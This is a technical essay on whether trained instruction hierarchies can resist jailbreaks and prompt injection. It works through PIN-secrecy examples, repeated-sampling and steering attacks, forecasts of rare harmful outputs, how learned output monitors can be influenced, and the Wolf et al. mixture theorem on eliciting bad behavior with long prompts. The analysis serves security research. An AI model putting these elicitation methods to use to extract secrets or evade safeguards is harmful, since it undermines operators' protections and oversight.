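# Theoretical limits on learned instruction priority under adversarial prompts

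## What an instruction priority is and what it means for it to hold

An instruction priority, or instruction hierarchy, is a rule that ranks the sources of the text a language model receives. The model follows a lower-ranked source only where it does not conflict with a higher-ranked one. Companies that deploy chat assistants and software agents depend on this ranking because a single conversation may contain a safety policy from the model's maker, instructions from a business, requests from a member of the public and the contents of a web page that anyone could have written. Developers train the ranking into the model. Some researchers have concluded from formal results that training can never make it secure. They interpret the results to mean that for every behavior to which the model gives a probability above zero, some prompt will bring it out. How far the proofs support that conclusion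 depends heavily on definitions, starting with what a language model computes.

### From a conversation to a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models with downloadable weights, gives a vocabulary of 201,088 of them. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each entry in the vocabulary is as the next one. Software then draws a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, writes it:

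P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after some prompt a model assigns probability 0.02 to the token "12", and then 0.5 to the token "34" after "12". The string "1234" then has probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. An ordinary model computes its probabilities by exponentiating a score for every token, and an exponential is never zero, so in theory any token could come next. The model's support is the set of outputs with probability above zero. Sampling software that discards unlikely tokens shrinks this set.

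The model receives messages from all parties as a single sequence of tokens. Code that Lambert calls the chat template joins the messages into that sequence. It marks each message's start and end with special tokens and names its source with a role label. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published account of how its models should behave, OpenAI writes the system messages, the application's developer writes the developer messages, and end users write the user messages. Tool messages contain whatever a program returned, so a web page normally arrives inside one. The application sets these labels, not the model, so a label is only as reliable as the application. If a developer pastes a stranger's document into a user message, the document carries the user's label.

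A model processes a role label as tokens, like the rest of its input. The label affects the output only to the extent that training has made the model respond to it. Experiments are needed to measure how accurately models identify these labels.

Training usually has several stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model to predict the next token across a large body of text (trillions of tokens for gpt-oss). The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows one such model completing a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name and then continuing into unrelated web text. Instruction fine-tuning keeps the same objective but switches the data to conversations in the chat format, usually counting only the predictions of tokens in the assistant's replies. Reinforcement learning has the model write whole replies, scores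 them, and changes the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. To teach gpt-oss its ranking, OpenAI collected conversations in which messages with different labels conflict and trained the models to follow the system message over the developer's and the developer's over the user's. Each of these stages changes how likely the model is to produce different continuations, without installing a rule that it later looks up.

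### Where the idea came from

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024). They argued that models were vulnerable because models often gave text from users and strangers the same priority as a developer's instructions. They compared this to an operating system in which every program runs in kernel mode, with access to everything. Their remedy divided lower-ranked instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. An aligned instruction shares the goals and limits of the higher-ranked text, so a car-sales bot should comply when a user asks it to speak Spanish. A misaligned instruction opposes those goals and limits or is merely unrelated to them, such as a request that the same bot explain the Navier-Stokes equation. The model should ignore misaligned instructions where it can and refuse where it cannot otherwise proceed.

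For aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. Applied to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method raised robustness by up to 63 percent on their tests and did far better than a system message that described the ranking. They still expected powerful attacks to succeed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits them with the first training-based response to the problem, extends their three levels to any number k, and uses five in its experiments.

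### The definition, and a secret PIN

The word "conflict" carries most of the weight in all this, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, pin it down with sets. Their order is system, developer, user, tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role. Working down from the top:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response lies in both sets;
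- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does.

Each role's instructions narrow the set of acceptable responses, but a role is skipped if its instructions would leave the set empty. A violation is a response outside the final set.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the ranking with an example in which the system message forbids revealing the PIN 1234 and the user asks for it. To show how the definition works, we can assume that only four responses are possible and that there is no developer or tool message.

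| Response | Satisfies the system message | Satisfies the user | In the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The PIN is 1234." | no | yes | no |
| "I can't share the PIN." | yes | no | yes |
| "I can't share it, but the bank can reset it." | yes | no | yes |
| "It is sunny in Rome." | yes | no | yes |

The system message rules out the first response. The user's request allows only that response, so no response satisfies both messages, and the request has no effect on the final set. If the user had asked what the letters PIN stand for, some responses would have satisfied both messages, and the final set would have contained only those.

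Oddly, the formula keeps the remark about Rome. Guo and colleagues want a refusal here, but the formula only excludes instructions, and it doesn't check relevance after skipping the user's message. It also treats each role's instructions as a block, which causes a related problem. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer sets up a math tutor that must help without giving away the answer, and a user asks it to solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0 and give just the answer. Read literally, the formula discards the whole message, including the equation. The response OpenAI approves factors the equation and asks which x makes it zero, so it follows the part of the request that the developer allows. The *Model Spec* avoids this problem by assigning authority to each instruction separately and by letting the later of two equal-ranked instructions take precedence.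 The set definition works better when applied to one instruction at a time.

Tool text is harder to fit into the formula. Suppose a user wants a summary of a web page, and the page contains a request to include a link to some site. A summary with the link satisfies every instruction, so the formula, with the tool as its fourth role, would require the link. Wallace and colleagues treat this request as an attack. OpenAI gives tool output no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction delegates some, so in effect the tool's constraint set contains every response. Even then, a summary with the link remains in the final set unless one reads the user's request as asking for a summary free of other people's additions. That reading is sensible, but it depends on judging what the user meant, which set intersection cannot do. A rule about a PIN avoids most of this difficulty, which is one reason to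 use PINs as examples.

A ranking can favor the less cautious instruction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. A user who asks for a roast should generally get one, because the default against abuse ranks below the user's request.

### How a ranking fails, and what can stand behind it

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its training or instructions forbid. Wallace and colleagues point out that a jailbreak often contradicts no earlier message in the conversation, since the rule it breaks may exist only in the model's training. Prompt injection is text in low-ranked input that gets a model to act against higher-ranked instructions, as when an email assistant follows an instruction in an incoming message to forward the user's inbox. Wallace and colleagues call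 an injection direct when the user tries to subvert the application, and indirect when the text arrives through a web page or a tool.

In an operating system, the processor and kernel enforce privilege regardless of what a program requests. Language models can have similar protection from outside the model. An application can keep the PIN out of the model's input, block any output that contains the string "1234", or ask the user to approve an email before sending it. These measures hold whatever probabilities the model computes, but a check covers only what it tests for. A filter for "1234", for example, can miss the number conveyed in another form. The output monitor that Guo and colleagues tested also runs outside the main model, but it is itself a language model judging whether the reply respected the ranking. Its verdict is therefore another learned behavior that an attacker can try to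 influence. Limits on what a model can learn apply to this kind of monitor as well as to the main model, but not to measures such as keeping the PIN out of the input.

### Measuring the gap between two behaviors

For a given prompt, add up the probabilities of all responses outside the final set. The total is the violation probability for that prompt. Several of the formal results also need a measure of how different two probability distributions are, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

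D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities when the outcomes come from P. Take two models and only two outcomes, refusing and revealing the PIN. Model P refuses with probability 0.9 and reveals with probability 0.1; model Q refuses with probability 0.99 and reveals with probability 0.01. With natural logarithms,

D(P‖Q) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144.

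If an observer watches model P without knowing whether it is P or Q, each reply raises the log-odds for P by 0.144 on average. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to log-odds of about 4.6, so about 32 replies will typically identify P. The measure is not symmetric. D(Q‖P) is about 0.071, so recognizing Q takes about twice as many replies, because Q produces little but refusals and they are weak evidence. If Q never revealed the PIN, D(P‖Q) would be infinite, because a single reply containing the PIN would prove that the model was P. Whether a proof works can therefore depend on whether a probability is zero or just very small, a difference that hardly matters in most engineering.

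### Three strengths of robustness

"The ranking holds" can mean at least three things. In each, the higher-ranked text stays fixed and the attacker writes only the lower-ranked text.

1. Exact robustness: the violation probability is zero on every prompt.
2. Worst-case robustness: on every prompt of up to L tokens, the violation probability is at most some small number ε. The highest violation probability over the allowed prompts is the worst-case violation rate.
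3. Budgeted robustness: an attacker with a fixed budget of attempts, computing time or money succeeds with at most some small probability δ.

Exact robustness implies worst-case robustness for every L and every ε. Under worst-case robustness, no prompt within the length limit L succeeds with probability above ε, so the probability that at least one of k attempts within that limit succeeds is at most kε. If ε is one in ten thousand, a hundred attempts have at most a 1 percent chance of success.

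Budgeted robustness does not imply worst-case robustness, and much of the argument over the formal results depends on this. Imagine a model that never reveals its PIN except after one particular string of 20 tokens, when it always does. Its worst-case violation rate is 1, the highest possible. But the gpt-oss vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰⁶ strings of that length, and an attacker who tried a billion of them at random would have a chance of about 10⁻⁹⁷ of finding the right one. A theorem that such a string exists refutes worst-case robustness but not budgeted robustness, at least against blind guessing. An attacker who can inspect the model's parameters may search far better, so a budget means little unless we also specify what the attacker can see.

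Published tests provide evidence mostly about attackers' budgets. Guo and colleagues paid people to act as adaptive attackers, who refine their attempts in response to the defense. Against a model trained for instruction priority, they averaged about 52 attempts per task and broke 11.7 percent of the tasks, although the success rate per attempt was 0.4 percent. Quoting either figure alone is misleading. Results from a fixed list of test prompts support even weaker conclusions. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.000 at protecting a password in the developer message from the user, and 0.965 when the password was in the system message. The perfect score covers only the prompts on the list, so it does not establish a bound for all prompts of that length or a zero probability of failure.

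### The model that always refuses

Exact robustness sounds unattainable, yet a trivial program has it. Let the program ignore its input and return "I can't help with that." For the rule "never reveal the PIN", its violation probability is zero on every prompt of every length, against any attacker with any budget. A claim that no system can be secure against all prompts is therefore false as it stands. (A model with the usual exponential output layer can only approach this behavior, since it always leaves some probability for other tokens.)

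The program does break the full definition of instruction priority, because when a user asks what PIN stands for, the final set contains only answers to the question, not refusals. But security tests usually score only the protective half of the definition. Guo and colleagues measure robustness as the share of conflicts in which the reply satisfies the highest-ranked constraints. On a rule like this one, the refusing program passes that test every time. They measure needless refusal separately. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) likewise separates its 365 scenarios without any conflict from its 2,323 with one. Wallace and colleagues had already noted that a model that never follows lower-ranked instructions would prevent prompt injection but be much less useful.

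An impossibility result thus needs a usefulness condition, which requires the model to do certain things as well as avoid others. A weak condition changes little, because a model barred from ever writing "1234" could hold normal conversations about almost everything and still meet the secrecy requirement as stated. The condition begins to matter when it requires the protected output in some other setting. Some of the benign tests of Guo and colleagues do this by changing the higher-ranked message so that revealing the PIN is allowed. The same model must then state the PIN under one system prompt and withhold it under another. The PIN therefore has to be in the model's support, and the user's text must not make the model reveal it when the system prompt requires secrecy.

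Even that is not contradictory, because a short hand-written program could read the system message, look for the permission, and ignore anything a user wrote about it. A proof that a language model cannot do the same must use some further fact about how such models compute or learn.

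## Why a nonzero probability does not by itself mean a prompt exists

An ordinary language model gives every token some probability, so it gives every text some probability, including texts that a higher-ranked instruction forbids. It does not follow that some prompt will bring out a forbidden text, although this is the fact people most often use to argue that one will. The mistake is easy to make because repeated sampling does bring out rare outputs and real models respond strongly to small changes in wording.

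### How small the numbers get

In the standard design, which *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) sets out, the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final matrix turns that list into the token scores, or logits. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A softmax over finite logits gives every token a nonzero probability, but that probability can be very small. A token whose logit is 30 below the highest has a probability of at most e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. A text of fifty tokens, each with a probability of one in a million given the tokens before it, has probability 10⁻³⁰⁰. Drawing a billion samples per second since the Big Bang would produce about 4 × 10²⁶ samples, far too few to expect that text among them.

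Forbidden replies are usually far more likely than that. Once a model has written "The PIN is", the digits may be likely to follow, so the first few tokens can account for most of the improbability. A very low probability for one exact text also means little by itself, since an ordinary fifty-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ if each token has a probability of one half.

Some of this residual probability is a by-product of training. The pretraining penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training favors giving every token at least a little probability. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) treat a language model as a weighted average of the true distribution of text and a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution.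 If the smoothing distribution has a weight of at most 20 percent and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries, a token that could never come next in a real text can still get a probability of up to about four in a million. They call this picture idealized, but if it is roughly right, a probability of that size need not indicate any hidden tendency in the model.

### Zeros that the decoder adds

The decoder, the software that picks tokens from the distribution, often changes the distribution first. In truncation sampling, as Hewitt and colleagues describe it, the decoder keeps an allowed set of tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and sets all others to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p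 with p = 0.95 makes every other continuation impossible. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, which leaves one possible reply per prompt.

Grammar-constrained decoding permits only tokens that can continue a valid output in a fixed format. If the format allows only "approve" or "deny", the model cannot output a PIN, whatever its logits. Rounding can also produce zero probabilities, because in 32-bit arithmetic the exponential of any number below about −104 rounds to 0.

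So the same network can give a behavior nonzero probability under one decoder and zero probability under another. A fixed grammar excludes the PIN on every prompt, but top-k sampling with k = 50 might exclude a digit that ranks 400th after one prompt and allow it after another prompt that raises it to third place. Truncation can therefore make the argument's premise false without making the system secure.

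### Elicitation by repetition

Suppose a prompt produces a violation with probability p and an attacker draws independent samples. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1/10,000 and n = 10,000, this is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. The expected number of successes is exactly one, yet more than a third of attackers with this budget would get nothing. A 99 percent chance takes about 46,000 attempts. (The two quantities are easy to confuse. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a million daily queries with a one-in-a-million risk each, and a footnote approximates the chance of at least one harmful output by 1. It is again 63 percent.)

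For any fixed p above zero, the formula approaches 1 as n grows. In practice the attacker needs roughly 1/p attempts, which is feasible when p is one in ten thousand but not when it is 10⁻³⁰⁰. Repetition also helps only if the decoder samples, because greedy decoding returns the same reply every time.

The formula assumes a single value of p, but p varies from request to request. Suppose half the requests in a set succeed on 2 percent of attempts and the other half never succeed. The average success rate is 1 percent, and with that value the formula predicts that 63 percent of requests will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The true figure is 43 percent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this variation by treating each request's success probability as an unknown drawn from a distribution.

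Angell and colleagues repeatedly sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, to five safety-trained models with downloadable weights. They drew 10,000 replies per request from each model, and a separate model judged the replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
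| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes compound just as the model's do. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag 63 percent of requests even if the model never misbehaved. The low figure for Olmo suggests this judge errs less often, so judging errors probably don't explain most of the rise for Llama-3.1-8B. They can have a much larger effect elsewhere. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100 percent when replies were checked only for refusal phrases, 50 percent when a language model graded them, and about 42 percent in an informal manual review.

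### Forecasting the worst prompt in a large deployment

A developer who tests a thousand prompts before release would like to know how bad the worst of the next hundred thousand will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply to it shows the behavior. They convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p) and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that exceed each one. They then extend the line to make the forecast.

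On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives about 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000, and a third division gives 1.78 for one in 100,000. The line therefore predicts probabilities of about 0.002 and 0.017, although no tested prompt came close to 0.017.

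To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a version of Anthropic's Claude tuned only for helpfulness to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, usually the probability that the model would produce a specific harmful sentence word for word. The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler log-normal fit. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal fit. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst query's probability would pass 0.5.

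A deployment can be likely to produce at least one violation even when no single query is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in ten thousand chance of eliciting a violation, at least one violation is almost certain, yet no user has found a prompt that reliably elicits one.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They trace such errors partly to tails that curve upward instead of following a straight line, and partly to rare kinds of prompt that a small sample misses. To show the second problem, they built a password game in which the system prompt contains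 a secret and 0.32 percent of the user prompts come from an optimizer that searched for ways to extract it. A sample of 44 prompts has about an 87 percent chance of containing none of the optimizer's prompts, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94 percent chance of containing at least one.

To fix this, they fine-tuned the model until the forecast became accurate. As a side effect, the highest leak probability on held-out passwords fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. It was still above zero, but too low for anyone to exploit by repeating those prompts. But the optimizer had targeted the original model, so the result does not show how the fine-tuned model would fare against an adaptive attacker.

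All these estimates depend on how the prompts are chosen. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of prompts that produced extremely long or repetitive answers. They used greedy decoding, so each prompt either did or did not produce the behavior. The estimated share varied substantially with the distribution they drew the prompts from. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. Their forecast concerns the worst of n random prompts, which can be far milder than the worst prompt that exists.

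### Elicitation by steering

Steering means finding one prompt that makes the behavior likely on each attempt. *The Great Pretender* (2026) scores attacks in two ways, counting an attack as successful if at least one of N attempts works, or only if all N do. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success and N = 1,000, the attack has a 63 percent chance of succeeding under the first rule and a 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ chance under the second.

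The argument from nonzero probability confuses these two statements:

- On every prompt, the behavior has a probability above zero.
- On some prompt, the behavior has a probability close to 1.

A model can have a nonzero probability of leaking a secret even if no prompt makes the leak likely. Suppose a model ignores its prompt and replies "I can't share the PIN" with probability 0.999 and "The PIN is 1234" with probability 0.001. The probability of a leak is 0.001 for every prompt of any length, so no search can find a prompt that raises it. An attacker who asks 1,000 times still has about a 63 percent chance of getting the PIN.

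Suppose a standard softmax model gives single-token replies. Its output matrix is zero, so the prompt has no effect, and fixed constants of 6.9 and 0 are added to the logits for refusing and leaking, respectively. This model satisfies worst-case robustness with ε = 0.001 at every prompt length. Giving every reply a nonzero probability therefore rules out exact robustness, but not a small worst-case violation rate.

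The argument still fails if we require the model to be useful. Let H be a hand-written program that follows the ranking perfectly and answers permitted questions. Before each reply, a random draw selects H with probability 0.999 and the leak with probability 0.001. This system responds to its users in almost every conversation, but no prompt can raise the probability of a leak, because the draw does not depend on the prompt.

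An output can also be always possible but never likely in a less artificial way. For example, three tokens could have logits −x, 0 and x, where x is a number the network computes from the prompt. The middle token has probability 1 / (1 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which is positive for every x but never more than 1/3, and one of the other two is always at least as likely. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that no input can make the most likely. They found some in 13 of 143 translation models and in none of 7 language models. These tokens were mostly rare junk, so the effect offers a PIN no practical protection.

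Prompts strongly affect what trained language models write. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without designing the rewordings as attacks. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 0.19. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such gains somewhat, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner. Prompts can evidently steer these models because of how the models respond to wording, which the softmax formula alone does not determine.

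### A forbidden string and a forbidden behavior

Even a prompt that guarantees a particular output may not break the priority rule. Suppose the system message tells the model to keep the PIN 1234 secret, and a user who is guessing asks it to repeat the sentence "The PIN is 1234." If the model would repeat the sentence with any four digits, its reply gives the user no information about the secret. If it refused only when the digits matched the real PIN, the refusal would confirm the guess. If the system message had instead forbidden the model from outputting those digits, repeating them would be a violation.

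Models that follow instructions will repeat most short sentences on request, so it is easy to find a prompt that makes a given sentence likely. Repeating the sentence is a failure of instruction priority only if a higher-ranked message forbids it, and a theorem about a fixed list of bad strings does not take that message into account.

A behavior can also take many forms, and its probability is the sum over all of them. Jones and colleagues point out that measuring one exact sentence misses the same instructions with the ingredients in reverse order. Checking only the start of a reply causes a similar undercount. Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer continuations from a 4-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning it. Of these, 388 leaked the password, 170 of them only after the first token.

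### Which form of the claim is true

The strongest wording appears in an April 2023 draft, *limitations of alignment in llms*. Its informal theorem is that if a model has a finite (meaning nonzero) probability of negative behavior, some prompt will produce that behavior "with probability 1". This is not true of every language model, since a model that ignores its prompt is a counterexample. It also cannot be literally true of a leak from a softmax model without truncation. Such a model gives every text a positive probability after every prompt, including a refusal, so the probability of a leak must be below 1.

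If a prompt gives a behavior a fixed positive probability, the chance of seeing that behavior at least once approaches 1 as an attacker draws more independent samples. Estimating how many samples the attacker would need requires knowing that probability.

The remaining claim is that some prompt can make the behavior as likely as the attacker wants, short of certainty. The published paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, states its result only "within the limits of this framework". The draft's framework also has assumptions that the informal theorem omits, chiefly that the model's distribution contains distinguishable well-behaved and ill-behaved components. Any premises that make the claim true must exclude the model that ignores its prompt, so they must include an assumption about how the probability of a violation changes with the prompt.

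## The mixture theorem on longer prompts and rare behaviors

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (final version at the machine-learning conference ICML, 2024), by Yotam Wolf, Noam Wies and three colleagues, makes an assumption of this kind. It treats a language model as a blend of two writers, one well behaved and one ill behaved. A prompt is evidence about which of them is writing. Given enough evidence for the ill-behaved writer, the whole model writes as that writer would, however unlikely that writer was at the start.

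### Two writers and one coin toss

The behavior score B gives every sentence a number between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for one kind of behavior, such as politeness. The score depends only on the sentence, not on who asked for it or what a system message allowed. The model's expected score after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it writes. If every sentence scores either −1 or +1, an expected score of −0.99 means that the next sentence is bad with probability 0.995.

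They then take P, the model's distribution over texts written without any prompt, and split it into two mixture components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋. The equation applies to whole texts, not single replies. It is as if one component were chosen at the start, P₋ with probability α and P₊ otherwise, and then generated the entire text.

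The two components must be easy enough to tell apart. Suppose we sample n sentences from P₋ and compute the KL divergence D(P₋‖P₊) for the next sentence. P₋ is β-distinguishable from P₊ if this divergence, averaged over all possible samples, exceeds β for every n. An observer reading text from P₋ then gains, on average, more than β in log-odds per sentence, however long the text already is. P₋ must also have an expected score of at most γ, a fixed negative number, after every possible prompt.

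### The odds after each sentence

Under these conditions, Theorem 1 guarantees that for every ε above zero, some prompt brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. The guaranteed length, in sentences, is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The proof follows the odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds that P₋ is writing, once the model has received a prompt s, are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

For a small α, the logarithm of these odds starts near −log(1/α). If a text s of n sentences is sampled from P₋, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) is a sum with one term per sentence. By distinguishability, each term averages more than β, so the sum averages more than βn. At least one text must reach the average, and that text serves as the prompt.

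After this prompt, the weight left on P₊ is below e^(−βn)/α. Scores span a range of 2, so the model's expected score lies within 2e^(−βn)/α of P₋'s own, which is at most γ. Setting this gap to ε/2 gives the length in the theorem. (A gap of ε would do, so the log 4 could be log 2.)

Take log 1/α = 24, which makes α about one in 26 billion, and ε = 0.01. The three logarithms are 24, 4.6 and 1.4, and they add up to 30. At β = 20 the guaranteed length is 1.5 sentences, which in practice means two. At β = 5 it is 6. If each sentence adds exactly 5 to the log-odds, they develop like this:

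| Sentences in the prompt | Log-odds of P₋ | Probability that P₋ is writing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | −14 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | −9 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 5 | +1 | 0.73 |
| 6 | +6 | 0.998 |

A tester who stopped at four-sentence prompts would see output from P₋ less than 2 percent of the time. At six sentences, almost all the output would come from P₋. If P₋ produces only bad sentences, the worst-case violation rate is above 0.99 for any length limit that allows six sentences.

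Making the behavior rarer helps little. If training cut α by a further factor of 26 billion, the guaranteed prompt at β = 5 would grow from 6 sentences to about 11. Even before that cut, eliciting the behavior by repetition would take about 26 billion attempts. If a model is such a mixture, a very low rate of bad behavior on ordinary prompts offers almost no protection against steering.

The proof needs only one suitable text, but in an appendix Wolf and colleagues show that most texts from P₋ work if they are long enough. Suppose the variance of the log ratio grows by less than σ² per sentence. A random text from P₋ then works with probability at least 1 − δ once it is longer than 4σ²/(β²δ) sentences and at least twice the length in Theorem 1. With their estimates of β = 20 and σ² = 50, five sentences are enough for a 90 percent chance, and 50 for a 99 percent chance.

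### Choosing the best of n replies

A developer could defend against adversarial prompts by sampling n replies to each prompt, scoring them and sending only the best one. Theorem 4 assumes the developer scores replies with the true score B, which no real scoring model matches. Even then, the adversarial prompt it guarantees is only (log n)/β sentences longer.

In the proof, the defense fails only when all n replies come from P₋. If the odds in favor of P₊ are a small number x, the probability of this is about 1 − nx. The attacker therefore has to make x smaller by a factor of n, which takes log n more evidence. In the example with β = 5, choosing among 1,000 replies after a six-sentence prompt lowers the chance of a bad reply from 99.8 percent to about 8 percent. An eight-sentence prompt raises it back above 99.9 percent.

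The proof counts every reply from P₋ as bad, but the theorem's conditions limit only the average score. Suppose P₋ writes a bad sentence 80 percent of the time and P₊ does so 1 percent of the time, regardless of the preceding text. If bad sentences score −1 and good ones +1, γ is −0.6 and the divergence is about 3.2 per sentence, so all the conditions hold. No prompt can raise the chance of a bad reply above 0.8, so the probability that twenty replies are all bad is at most 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. The best of the twenty therefore has an expected score of at least 0.97, whereas Theorem 4 predicts a score near −0.6 for some prompt. The theorem is correct if P₋ is always bad, but not for every P₋ that its stated conditions allow.

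### A component that never reforms

Any model can be written as a mixture, because any distribution can be split into weighted parts in endlessly many ways. Wolf and colleagues suggest giving each source of training text its own component and then grouping the sources of worse text into P₋. One side of such a split will always score at least as badly as the whole model, but it need not behave badly after every prompt. For example, an abusive forum also contains apologies, moderators' warnings and questions about the weather, and a component that had learned the forum's text would often continue politely after a prompt resembling one of those.

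A critic of the 2023 draft proposed a counterexample that overlooked this condition, and later withdrew it. In the counterexample, a model replies to an empty prompt with A (probability 0.8) or C (0.2), and to any other prompt with A (0.8) or B (0.2). Only C is bad. The model is split into P₊, which always writes A, and P₋, which writes C first and B from then on. The two never produce the same sentence, so their divergence is infinite, and P₋ always begins with a bad sentence. Yet no prompt can raise the probability of C above 0.2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the condition must hold for every prompt and this P₋ writes only good sentences after its first. The split also gives the wrong probabilities for whole texts, since the model writes A followed by B with probability 0.16 but neither component can write that pair.

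The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption of a permanently bad component. In the strictest case, P₋ writes only bad sentences, so for every N the full model produces N bad sentences in a row with probability at least α. This probability is a product q₁q₂…q_N, in which each factor is the chance that the next sentence is bad given that all the earlier ones were. Since the product never falls below α, its factors must approach 1. So after some run of bad sentences another one is nearly certain, which is the theorem's conclusion. If log 1/α = 24, at least one of the first 2,400 factors must exceed 0.99, because 0.99²⁴⁰⁰ is less than e⁻²⁴.

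That argument does not use distinguishability at all. What β adds is speed, by cutting thousands of sentences to six. The assumption that P₋ exists, with positive weight and permanently bad, more or less amounts to assuming that bad text feeds on itself until nothing else is likely. (For the model that ignores its prompt, the factors never rise, the product shrinks to zero, and there is no such component.)

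Real models have a limited context window, so only finitely many factors matter, and a softmax model without truncation always has a positive α. But α may be so small that the prompt the theorem guarantees is as long as the window. A nonzero probability of bad behavior therefore doesn't ensure that α is large enough for the theorem to be useful.

People tend to omit this condition when they cite the result. *Emergence World* (2026), which describes a platform for testing groups of AI agents over long periods, credits the paper with proving that bounded-length prompts can elicit any behavior to which the base model gives positive probability. Wolf and colleagues write on their own conference slides that a model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt". Both statements are true only under the theorem's premises.

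### Skipping sentences and changing character

A model could violate the theorem's premises in two fairly natural ways. It could ignore part of its prompt, or it could let a bad character turn good partway through a text.

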